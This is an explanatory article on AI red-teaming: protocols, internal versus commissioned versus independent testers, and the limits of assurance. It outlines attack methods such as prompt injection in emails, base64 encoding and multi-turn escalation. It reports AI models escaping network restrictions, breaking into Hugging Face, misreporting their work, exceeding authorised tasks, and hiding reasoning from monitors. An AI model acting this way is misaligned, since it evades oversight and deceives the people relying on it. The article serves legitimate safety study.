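# Red-teaming protocols for AI assurance: internal and external teams, their scope and their independence

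## What a red team does and what assurance requires of it

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before a real adversary does. In artificial intelligence (AI), the attackers may be people or programs, and the target is usually a large language model or a product built around one. The developer's staff, hired experts, independent evaluators, government institutes, auditors and members of the public all do this work. Each exercise follows a protocol, a set of written rules covering who tests what, with what access and for how long, how the testers record their findings, and who may publish them. Developers use the results to repair their systems. Regulators, customers and the public would like to use them as assurance, meaning evidence that lets someone outside the developer rely on a claim about a system's safety.

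### Origins and definition

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems, and AI developers took the term from that field. Its use in AI spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that date.

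President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", commonly carried out under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. These flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The news site CyberScoop reported that a later Trump order keeps a largely voluntary framework under which companies test new models with the government before release. Definitions similar to Biden's are still in use. Majumdar and colleagues use a working definition in nearly the same words, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for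 misuse.

The definition is loose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that it covers more than security and does not strictly require adversarial methods, which makes red-teaming easy to confuse with related kinds of testing, such as benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on two models and compare the scores. Red-teamers usually adapt their approach to what the system does, so they can find failures that nobody wrote down beforehand, but their results are much harder to compare.

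Penetration testing is an older practice from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its glossary as an attempt, typically under specific constraints, to get past a system's security features. NIST uses the term *red team exercise* for a larger simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes, which assesses the organisation's security as a whole. An AI system can also fail without a security breach, by giving a harmful answer to a customer who logged in normally.

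An audit examines the company as well as its product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the leading AI developers. At the more demanding levels, auditors would read internal safety documents and interview staff across several departments. A red-team result could be one piece of evidence in such an audit.

### What a protocol has to settle

Suppose a developer is about to release a chat assistant and claims that its safeguards will stop the assistant from helping anyone with a dangerous biological task. Safeguards are measures against harmful use or behaviour, in this case refusals trained into the model, a filter that screens requests and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A red team's job is to test the developer's claim.

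The team needs to know exactly what it is attacking. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as the algorithm that makes predictions or decisions after training on data, and a system as one or more models combined with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. The trained refusals are the only one of the assistant's safeguards that belongs to the model. Testers who attack the model alone may therefore report failures that the filter would have caught, and may miss failures that arise only in the finished product, such as when it exchanges data with a search engine. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed after a workshop in December 2024 that most exercises nonetheless test models in isolation. Majumdar and colleagues want a much wider scope, with a red team that starts when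 a project is only an idea and asks whether the problem needs AI at all. That may be good management, but it would not settle the developer's claim about the assistant, which concerns the product as users will meet it.

Whoever runs the test, the protocol then has to answer the same practical questions.

| Choice | In the biological test |
|---|---|
| Threat model (who might cause which harm, and how) | A beginner or a trained biologist? One conversation or weeks of effort? |
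| System version | An early model, the final model, or the whole product with filter and monitoring? |
| Access | Only the ordinary chat window, or also a copy of the model without safeguards? |
| Testers | Biologists, professional testers, programs or a mixture? Who selects them? |
| Time | An afternoon or several weeks? How many attempts? |
| Record of findings | Successes only, or every attempt, with a grade for severity? |
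| Publication | Who writes the report, and who may cut or delay it? |
| Decision | Does a bad result delay the release, lead to a repair, or change nothing? |

Version and access matter because the assistant keeps changing until its release, and often afterwards. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and can give any of them to a red team. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards shows developers what risks they will have to contain, but the checkpoint is harder to use, may not display everything the finished model can do, and differs in its safety from the product. Testing the released product shows how the safeguards operate in practice, but by then users already have it.

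Access to a version without safeguards also helps testers interpret a failure to get useful answers to dangerous requests from the finished assistant. The safeguards may have worked, but the model may also lack the knowledge, or the testers may have asked badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, so that testers don't mistake a poor result for a lack of ability. CSET noted that people often use the term interchangeably with "red-teaming", and suggested that a test of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. If only the unguarded model completes the task, the safeguards stopped the guarded one. If neither completes it, the test has barely challenged the safeguards, and the developer cannot assume the result will hold for a more capable future model.

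The choice of testers matters because somebody has to judge whether an answer is correct and whether it adds anything. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Ahmad and colleagues ask whether a model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved. A tester without training in biology can see that the assistant answered but can't judge whether the answer would help.

Even the wording of the instructions can change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions differed on thirteen dimensions. Time limits, for example, ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. They gave each version to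 the same automated attacker and tested the resulting 22,500 attacks on five models. The broadest and the most precise descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Because the attacker was automated, the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. Still, two teams that both report "no failures" in the biological test may have looked for different things, and Feffer and colleagues reasonably want the instructions published with the results.

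The quality of a red team's finding does not determine who must act on it. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (Defense Science Board, 2003), a review for the US Department of Defense, described a programme in which small groups of young officers and engineers, with no classified information, devised ways around American missile defences. They often built the devices, and several of these performed in flight tests. After more than a dozen such projects, the Board could not tell whether the programme had much affected missile defence.

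### Finding flaws and giving assurance

A developer that wants to improve the assistant needs its red team to find failures, and each failure is useful on its own. Someone who wants to rely on the assistant cares about the failures that nobody found. A hundred refusals do not prove the developer's claim, because a single correct and harmful answer would still refute it. CSET concludes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that it is absent, and that readers should treat a result as a snapshot under specific conditions, not as an assurance of safety.

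That is right about proof, but a clean result can still be evidence, and sometimes strong evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how strong. Call the share of attempts that yield harmful help the harm rate, and suppose that the assistant is either risky, with harm rate *p*, or acceptable, with half that rate. If *n* independent attempts produce no harm at all, the odds that the assistant is the risky one shrink by the factor

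((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

The factor is about 0.07 for 520 attempts (the size of the public safety benchmark AdvBench) and a harm rate of one in a hundred, so a clean result cuts the odds to roughly a fourteenth of what they were. At one in a thousand the factor is 0.77, and at one in ten thousand it is 0.97, where a clean result is almost no evidence. The true rates for biological misuse are contested and largely unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that they are at the rare end. But a developer that cites a few hundred refusals has to say which harm rate they rule out. The figures also describe a fixed list of prompts, and skilled testers can learn more from each attempt if their methods succeed against unsafe systems and fail against safe ones.

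Inferring safety from a test requires more than a sufficient number of attempts. Kaur adds that the test must resemble deployment, so the attempts on the assistant should look like those that real misusers would make. The assistant must also perform well on requests outside the test. Otherwise, it may have learned to pass the test without becoming safer.

Assurance also means that people outside the organisation need to see the red team's work. The Defense Science Board describes a red team as something an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans. It lists leaks to outsiders among the causes of failure, because they make decision makers lose confidence in the team. But a regulator or customer needs enough of the record to check who tested what, and how. The record of the biological test should not be disclosed in full, because an account of successful attempts could help someone misuse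 the model. Someone has to decide what to withhold, and it matters whether that person works for the developer.

### Scope and independence

Scope covers the systems, risks, attackers and stages of development that an exercise may examine. Independence is freedom from the developer in selection, payment, method, conclusions and publication. The military record shows that the two can vary separately, though people tend to conflate them, assuming that insiders see everything and outsiders are independent. The Defense Science Board listed access to the target's details and independence to criticise as separate items among the principles behind a long-lived US Navy programme that looks for weaknesses in missile submarines, and remarked that the level of access can be varied.

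Its other cases support this. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment, the opposing commander was part of the exercise and had been promised some free play, but the organisers orchestrated events in a way that precluded it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published a technical critique of missile defence in 2000, answered to nobody in the programme but had to work from outside it. A commission that Congress created to assess the ballistic missile threat was independent and saw the same data as the intelligence agencies. It reached different conclusions from theirs in 1998, and the Board thought that perhaps no other external effort had affected the management of missile defence as much. Congress's backing may explain part of that influence.

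Who runs the biological test affects how much the testers can access and how much the developer controls. An internal red team, made up of the developer's employees, can try every checkpoint, switch the filter on and off and report each failure to the engineers the same day, but the developer decides whether anyone else hears of it. Commissioned testers, as in OpenAI's external campaigns, are outsiders selected by the developer, which also sets their scope. They may know more biology than the staff, but the developer still chooses the version they test, writes their instructions and receives the record. An independent evaluator chooses its own methods, grades the answers itself and draws its own conclusions. However, it may see only the near-final product for a few weeks, and the developer may have the right to remove passages from its report before publication. If none of the three finds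 a failure, the internal team has probably searched the most versions of the assistant, and the independent evaluator has had the least reason to stop early.

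## The case for the developer's own red team

An internal red team can start work before outsiders have anything to test. Its members have access to every checkpoint and can find out what data the model was trained on. If they discover a way to extract dangerous instructions, they can report it to the people who will fix it without revealing it to anyone outside the company.

Starting early matters more now that models can cause trouble during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an article mainly about another model, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An outside evaluator waiting for a finished product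 would have come too late. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model it launched that month, lists an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. Models of this kind must pass it before staff may use them.

OpenAI also encrypts the checkpoints of such models. Each outside laboratory that receives a copy without safeguards gives thieves another place to steal it from, which is a good reason to keep some tests in-house. The developer can also act on what it learns. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, a step an outside evaluator could only have recommended.

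### How Microsoft's AI Red Team records a finding

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and has documented its methods unusually well. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 16% were plugins, 15% were copilots (assistants built into other software) and only 24% were bare models. CSET had observed that most exercises test models in isolation. A team inside the company is well placed to test the whole product, because it has access to it before launch.

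The team breaks each finding down into the same parts. The table shows these parts for an email assistant, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use as an example to explain the scheme, and for two of their real operations.

| Part | Email assistant | Video-processing service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user | A user in distress |
| Technique | Hides an instruction in an email that the assistant will summarise | Scans the service, then uploads a malicious video file | Talks about depression or self-harm over several turns |
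| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | An outdated software component | Poor safety training |
| Impact | A malicious link leads to stolen data or malware | Access to internal resources | Harm to the user's mental health |

The record also includes the exact procedure, so others can reproduce the attack. Where possible, the team matches its techniques to two public catalogues of attack methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

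Testers plan by working through the table from the bottom up. They first ask what harm the product could do where people will use it, then work back to the ways of causing it. A model that helps with creative writing poses less risk than the same model summarising patient records. Testers also narrow the search by considering the model's abilities. Large models can often read base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits, so an attacker may be able to get a forbidden request past them by encoding it. A small model may not understand base64, in which case testing it for this attack would waste time.

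The actor a red team simulates can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to stumble on harmful content than for an attacker to extract the same content on purpose. A team that only tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, would not test how the model responds to a user in distress.

The scheme does not record how often an attack works. This matters more for a language model, which may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, than for a conventional software flaw, which usually behaves the same way each time. In a test of gender bias, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Anyone who wants to rely on the product needs to know how often a problem occurs as well as what the problem is.

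### What the 100 products taught the team

Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. Much academic research uses gradients, which are calculated inside the model and show which changes to an input will push the model towards a chosen output. These methods need heavy computation and usually full access to the model. Microsoft's testers wrote a request for illegal content on a picture, and a model that reads images complied, though it usually refused the same request when they typed it.

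Their more elaborate attacks combined several weaknesses in a product. In one operation, they used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They would not have found this route by testing the model alone.

Automation let the team test more widely. Its open-source tool PyRIT generates variations of a prompt, applies encodings and known jailbreaks, conducts whole conversations with the target and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people in charge, because a model can recognise hate speech but is unreliable at assessing medical or weapons advice. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's researchers have since found gaps in the validity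 of common red-teaming metrics and of tests in which one AI system grades another.

The last of the eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Repairs therefore cannot make a jailbreak impossible, but they can make it take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. This requires repeated rounds of attack and repair, which are much easier to arrange inside a company than with an external team.

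### Attack, repair, attack again

Microsoft used such rounds to train Phi-3, a family of language models small enough that one of them runs on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) divides each round into five stages:

1. The developers assemble examples of safe behaviour, including new ones based on the red team's earlier findings.
2. They train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary training data so that it stays useful.
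3. They run benchmarks and choose the versions worth attacking.
4. The red team attacks those versions.
5. The developers combine the benchmark results with the red team's findings to decide what the next round should repair.

The red team worked separately from the people who did the safety training, and its list of harms did not necessarily match theirs. It played two kinds of attacker. One simply asked for harmful content, while the other used encodings, published jailbreaks and conversations that began innocently and escalated. The team used PyRIT for much of the testing and checked its scores by hand.

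After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content when Microsoft tested them on prompts the red team had used. The team's findings had also shaped the training examples, so the figure mainly indicates progress on kinds of attack the company already knew about, and fixing only known flaws can leave others in place.

The testers also used their knowledge of the training process to decide what to test next. The safety training for Phi-3.5, the next version, was in English only, so the team brought in fluent speakers to try Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals were about equally reliable in English and the other three languages. But over several turns of role-play, the larger Phi-3.5 model produced violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

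Anthropic described a similar but mostly automated loop in June 2024. One model generates attacks that are likely to bring out a harmful behaviour, and the developers train the target model on the results, then repeat the process. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, from the same year, put more emphasis on separating testers from developers. Besides the tests that developers used to improve the model, a group outside the development team ran what Google called assurance evaluations at major milestones, for the company's internal governance. The group withheld its test sets from the developers and passed back only general findings.

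Microsoft's practice gives engineers more information for fixing the model, because they learn exactly what failed. Google's practice lets the company reuse its test after the repair and still get a meaningful result. A developer that wants both benefits needs two sets of attacks and has to keep the second from the people training the model.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

Internal tests can stop a product's release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model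 "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

OpenAI lost a release and some months of work by holding the model back, but it can still use the underlying model. Mint reported that the new version was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard. More persistent agents finish more of their work, but they may also continue when they should have asked for permission. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and train the correct behaviour with rewards.

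Outsiders could confirm very little of OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra. They could see that OpenAI had withdrawn a planned product and that a named executive had given the reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also found that in a simulation the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. That result makes OpenAI's account plausible, but it is evidence about a different model.

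Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the pass mark, nobody outside the company could work out how far the model fell short or whether the version already on sale would have passed. The press accounts also did not make clear whether a red team or routine evaluations had found the problems.

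OpenAI had other reasons to look cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed calls to slow AI development, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Even so, its explanation is believable, because a company that sells agents has little to gain from announcing, a day before its developer conference, that its newest agent misreports its own work.

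### The company grades its own work

The same reasoning doesn't apply to clean results. A developer that reports one chose the attacks, decided how long to continue and set the pass mark, and it earns money if the model passes. Outsiders can't tell an unsafe model that slipped through from a safe one. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The objection therefore concerns only what other people may conclude from an internal team's results, and the team is still useful for fixing the model.

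Defenders of internal testing reply that a company can separate the testers from the builders, as Microsoft has partly done. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company's AI Red Team is independent of every product team and tests the models and products designated high-risk. Teams that build the other models and products generally do their own manual red-teaming, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch. Whether a product is tested independently therefore depends largely on who assigns its risk level. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and the answers automatically determine which requirements apply. Microsoft has recently added quality controls to this process.

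Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Its independent AI Red Team carried out a little over 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the team probably attacked only a small share of what the company released. Concentrating on the riskiest products makes sense if the company has identified them correctly.

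Separate reporting lines protect a tester from the manager whose product she criticises, but they do less to counter the interest that everyone at the company has in releasing products. Microsoft's red team is responsible only for identifying risks, and product teams develop the fixes. Above them, a Responsible AI Council meets quarterly, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Scott therefore helps lead both the oversight and the business being overseen. A board committee hears regularly from the responsible-AI leaders, and employees can raise AI concerns under a whistleblower policy that Microsoft updated in the past year. These channels make it harder to hide a bad result. Microsoft also promises to pause development if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, but the company itself judges what is sufficient.

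Publishing the results in a system card gives outsiders more evidence, and developers do publish unflattering results. According to the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. The model was also unusually good at detecting when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to normal use. OpenAI released it anyway. The disclosures made it possible for readers to dispute that decision, but OpenAI had still chosen which tests to run and how to describe them.

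System cards also leave out the most useful evidence. They accompany releases, so a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company may never get one. The GPT-6.1 Astra results would have shown outsiders what leads OpenAI to withhold a model in practice. To check later claims of safety, outsiders would need the tests and thresholds for rejected models as well as released ones.

Outside review of a company's internal reports can add a second judgement, provided the reviewers see the underlying records and can disagree publicly. But it cannot easily make up for attacks that nobody tried. Microsoft has an experienced team of its own, but it also brings in outsiders for the testing. Over the past year it worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight more firms and government institutes that know about dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.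 It has also started an alliance of outside researchers, which Siva Kumar (2026) presented in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that tests for national-security risks have to be done together with governments, because only their institutes and the agencies they work with have the necessary expertise.

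## Outside experts chosen and directed by the developer

A company cannot employ a specialist in every field where its models might do harm, but it can hire specialists for a few weeks. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and Ahmad and colleagues also name law, medicine and regional politics as subjects on which outsiders add knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adds classified subjects in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments. A company may lack both the data and the expertise to design a test on these subjects.

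Commissioned testers also don't share the builders' assumptions. OpenAI had built defences into its image generator DALL-E to block sexually explicit pictures. Outside testers got past them with "visual synonyms", harmless-sounding descriptions of things that look like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

Outside testers sign a contract that keeps their work confidential. This lets a small group work with an unreleased model that has no safeguards, which no developer would put on the open internet, and with a newly discovered jailbreak, which could help attackers if it leaked before the developer fixed the flaw.

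### OpenAI's procedure

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described the method OpenAI had developed since it first used outside testers, for DALL-E 2, in 2022. The method begins with a threat model, and OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen early test results and know what the new model is likely to be able to do. They chose natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4 but were more concerned about misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3, so the two campaigns needed different testers. OpenAI recruits academics, specialist firms and members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts. Once they start work, the testers can suggest other things to look for.

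OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four types of access.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Which dangerous abilities are emerging, and so what OpenAI will have to contain | Everything the finished model can do, or how safe the product will be |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether its trained refusals hold, and what later training has added to its abilities | How safe the product will be, because other safeguards are still missing |
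| Unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | Whether some of the system's safeguards, such as filters, also hold | Whether OpenAI would detect and stop an abuser, because that part may not be running yet |
| Released product | How everything works together, including tools and the enforcement of usage rules | Anything in time to protect the first users |

None of the four includes access to the model's internal workings. Ahmad and colleagues think that deeper access might help with thorough elicitation but that these four are enough to assess the risks of releasing a model.

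The testers also need an interface and instructions. A programming interface lets them send prompts automatically, while the consumer product comes closest to real use. OpenAI has also built feedback platforms that show several answers side by side with set questions about them. To discover new risks, it gives testers open-ended instructions. For a more structured test, it can specify the subjects, the threat models and the format of the results. Testers typically record each prompt with the model's answer, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for the severity rating.

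Finally, OpenAI turns the findings into repeatable tests. Staff first check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour, and if none does, they have to write one or change their description of how the model should behave. The testers' prompts can then be used to build a larger test. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 generated many new prompts from the originals. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check that this language model refused or adequately rewrote every prompt that broke the rules. Human campaigns are slow and expensive, whereas an automated test lets OpenAI check later versions for the same problem at little cost.

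The testing of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, shows how well this procedure can work. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested several versions of the model over a period of months. They found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which a list of known harms could easily have missed. This behaviour raised a risk of fraud and impersonation, and users would not want it anyway. OpenAI decided that the assistant should keep to its preset voices, then built safeguards and an automated test to catch departures from them. The testers' varied voices and accents also gave the company material for checking whether GPT-4o performed and refused equally well for different speakers.

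### What OpenAI has changed since 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI announced in *Early access for safety testing* that safety researchers could apply for early access to its next models. It has since added a bounty programme for safety flaws and started to place outside evaluators inside the company. Organisations with their own testing methods have also become prominent. The testers for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included the biosecurity group SecureBio, the security firm Pattern Labs and Microsoft's AI Red Team. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that some outside testers received early checkpoints and at least one had a version without safety training or filters. The longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks.

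The models have also changed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. Pairs of prompts and answers, which record such a test well, are a poor record of an agent that works for hours with software tools. Ahmad and colleagues had already expected that documentation would have to change for models that call on other systems.

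The outside tester may also build the environment in which an agent is tested. Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error at Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, had let models reach the internet during hacking exercises that were meant to be isolated from it. OpenAI responded by working to strengthen the environments that third parties use. The incident weakens the argument from confidentiality, because a tester's contractual duty of secrecy doesn't stop an agent from getting out of a badly configured network.

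### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes for bringing in outsiders. Each purpose would lead to quite different work on the chat assistant whose developer claims it won't help anyone with a dangerous biological task.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Outsiders might rerun some of its tests, especially those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. They might examine the design of the tests and ask, for example, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they might review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release, looking for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

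For robustness, the assessors test the claim with their own methods. The Forum's examples are METR, which has developed tasks for measuring whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. This category also includes attempts to break the assistant's safeguards. A conclusion becomes more credible if several groups reach it by different methods.

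Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra labour. For example, a biologist might design a test that the company then uses internally. Much of OpenAI's 2024 procedure fits this description, although the attack on DALL-E's defences tested robustness.

A biologist who helps to write the developer's test will probably improve it, but the developer still runs the test and interprets the result. The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. A customer who reads that "external experts" took part therefore needs to know which of the three jobs they did. Work labelled "robustness" may not have been external, because the Forum allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of it.

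Confirmation would give outsiders the most direct check on a developer's claim, but replicating a test may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult to achieve, and it also advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary. It adds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

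### Amazon's hired specialists

Amazon (2025) described its outside testing in unusual detail in the technical report on its Nova models. For biology, it hired a team at the consultancy Deloitte that had previously been the firm Gryphon Scientific. The team asked the model 30 questions about science that could help someone develop or use biological weapons. It judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to someone who wanted to do harm, and it probed further when the first answer looked worrying. Thirty questions can reveal whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but they would probably miss a harmful answer that it gives once in a thousand attempts.

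Nemesys Insights, which tested for radiological and nuclear risks, began with an exercise closer to real misuse. Eight specialists formed two teams and worked through two scenarios. In one, a violent group acquires and uses cobalt-60, a radioactive material. In the other, a group obtains highly enriched uranium and moves it across borders. The teams built and refined their plans over a six-hour cycle. Nemesys then tested individual prompts and ran uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model than without it. Eight people are enough to find where a model might help a plotter, but too few to measure with any confidence how much it helps.

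The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, tested how the models handled 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical warfare agents, and whether someone could combine separate purchases into something dangerous. ActiveFence, a content-safety firm, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories, such as hate speech and political misinformation.

Amazon says it used the testers' feedback to improve the models during development. It did not publish the scores or pass marks with its account of the methods, so readers know that competent people looked for these dangers but not what they found. Amazon also says it chose its partners partly for their work with other AI developers. That work is a sensible sign of experience, but if the same few firms test most of the industry's models, anything they habitually overlook will go unnoticed at several companies.

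### What developers promise in writing

A developer that used outside experts for one model doesn't have to use them for the next unless it has promised to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined such promises for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard.

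One criterion is whether independent outsiders review a company's methods of testing for dangerous abilities. No company scored above 25%, the mark for a partial treatment with sparse detail. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, and the coding start-up Magic scored 25%, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon scored 10%. Scores were a little higher for having outsiders replicate the tests or run them in the company's place. Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and no other company more than 10%. All twelve companies scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently.

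Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company may do more than its score suggests. Amazon scored 25%, although four outside groups tested Nova. The AI company xAI scored 10% on replication, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers a model without safeguards for more than five weeks. The scores for G42 and Anthropic also need care, because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score in February 2026. The zeros are harder to discount, because promising not to interfere with a report requires no new science, and a company gives up little by promising unless it expects to want changes.

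### Who chooses the questions

The main objection to commissioned testing is that the developer controls everything from the choice of questions to, in most cases, what is reported publicly. It can therefore get a reassuring result even if everyone acts honestly. The developer writes the instructions, for example, and Feffer and colleagues found that the wording of instructions alone changed how often an automated attacker succeeded.

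The terms that the Future of Life Institute collected from companies in 2025 support much of this. OpenAI's testers worked on the unreleased GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval before publishing their findings. OpenAI summarized their results and let them check the summary for factual accuracy, but it made the final decision on what went into the system card. Google DeepMind paid the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro for their time and let them choose their own methods. But it did not name them, and its own staff graded the severity of what they found and wrote the reports. xAI didn't name its testers either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called external reviews across the industry "far from independent".

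Developers reply that much of this control has a legitimate purpose. An unedited report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or a working jailbreak. OpenAI argues that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". In November 2025 it published more about the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for them. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. It pays assessors with money or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable.

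Such terms rule out the crudest pressure on testers, though payment might still influence them in subtler ways. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI applies the terms because they don't see the drafts. A rule about what the company may delete also doesn't address questions it never asked anyone to investigate.

OpenAI also let evaluators publish without its approval once GPT-5 was out, if they tested the released model independently. This concession covers only one of the four types of access. Evaluators still needed the company's consent to publish findings about the unguarded versions, which show what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

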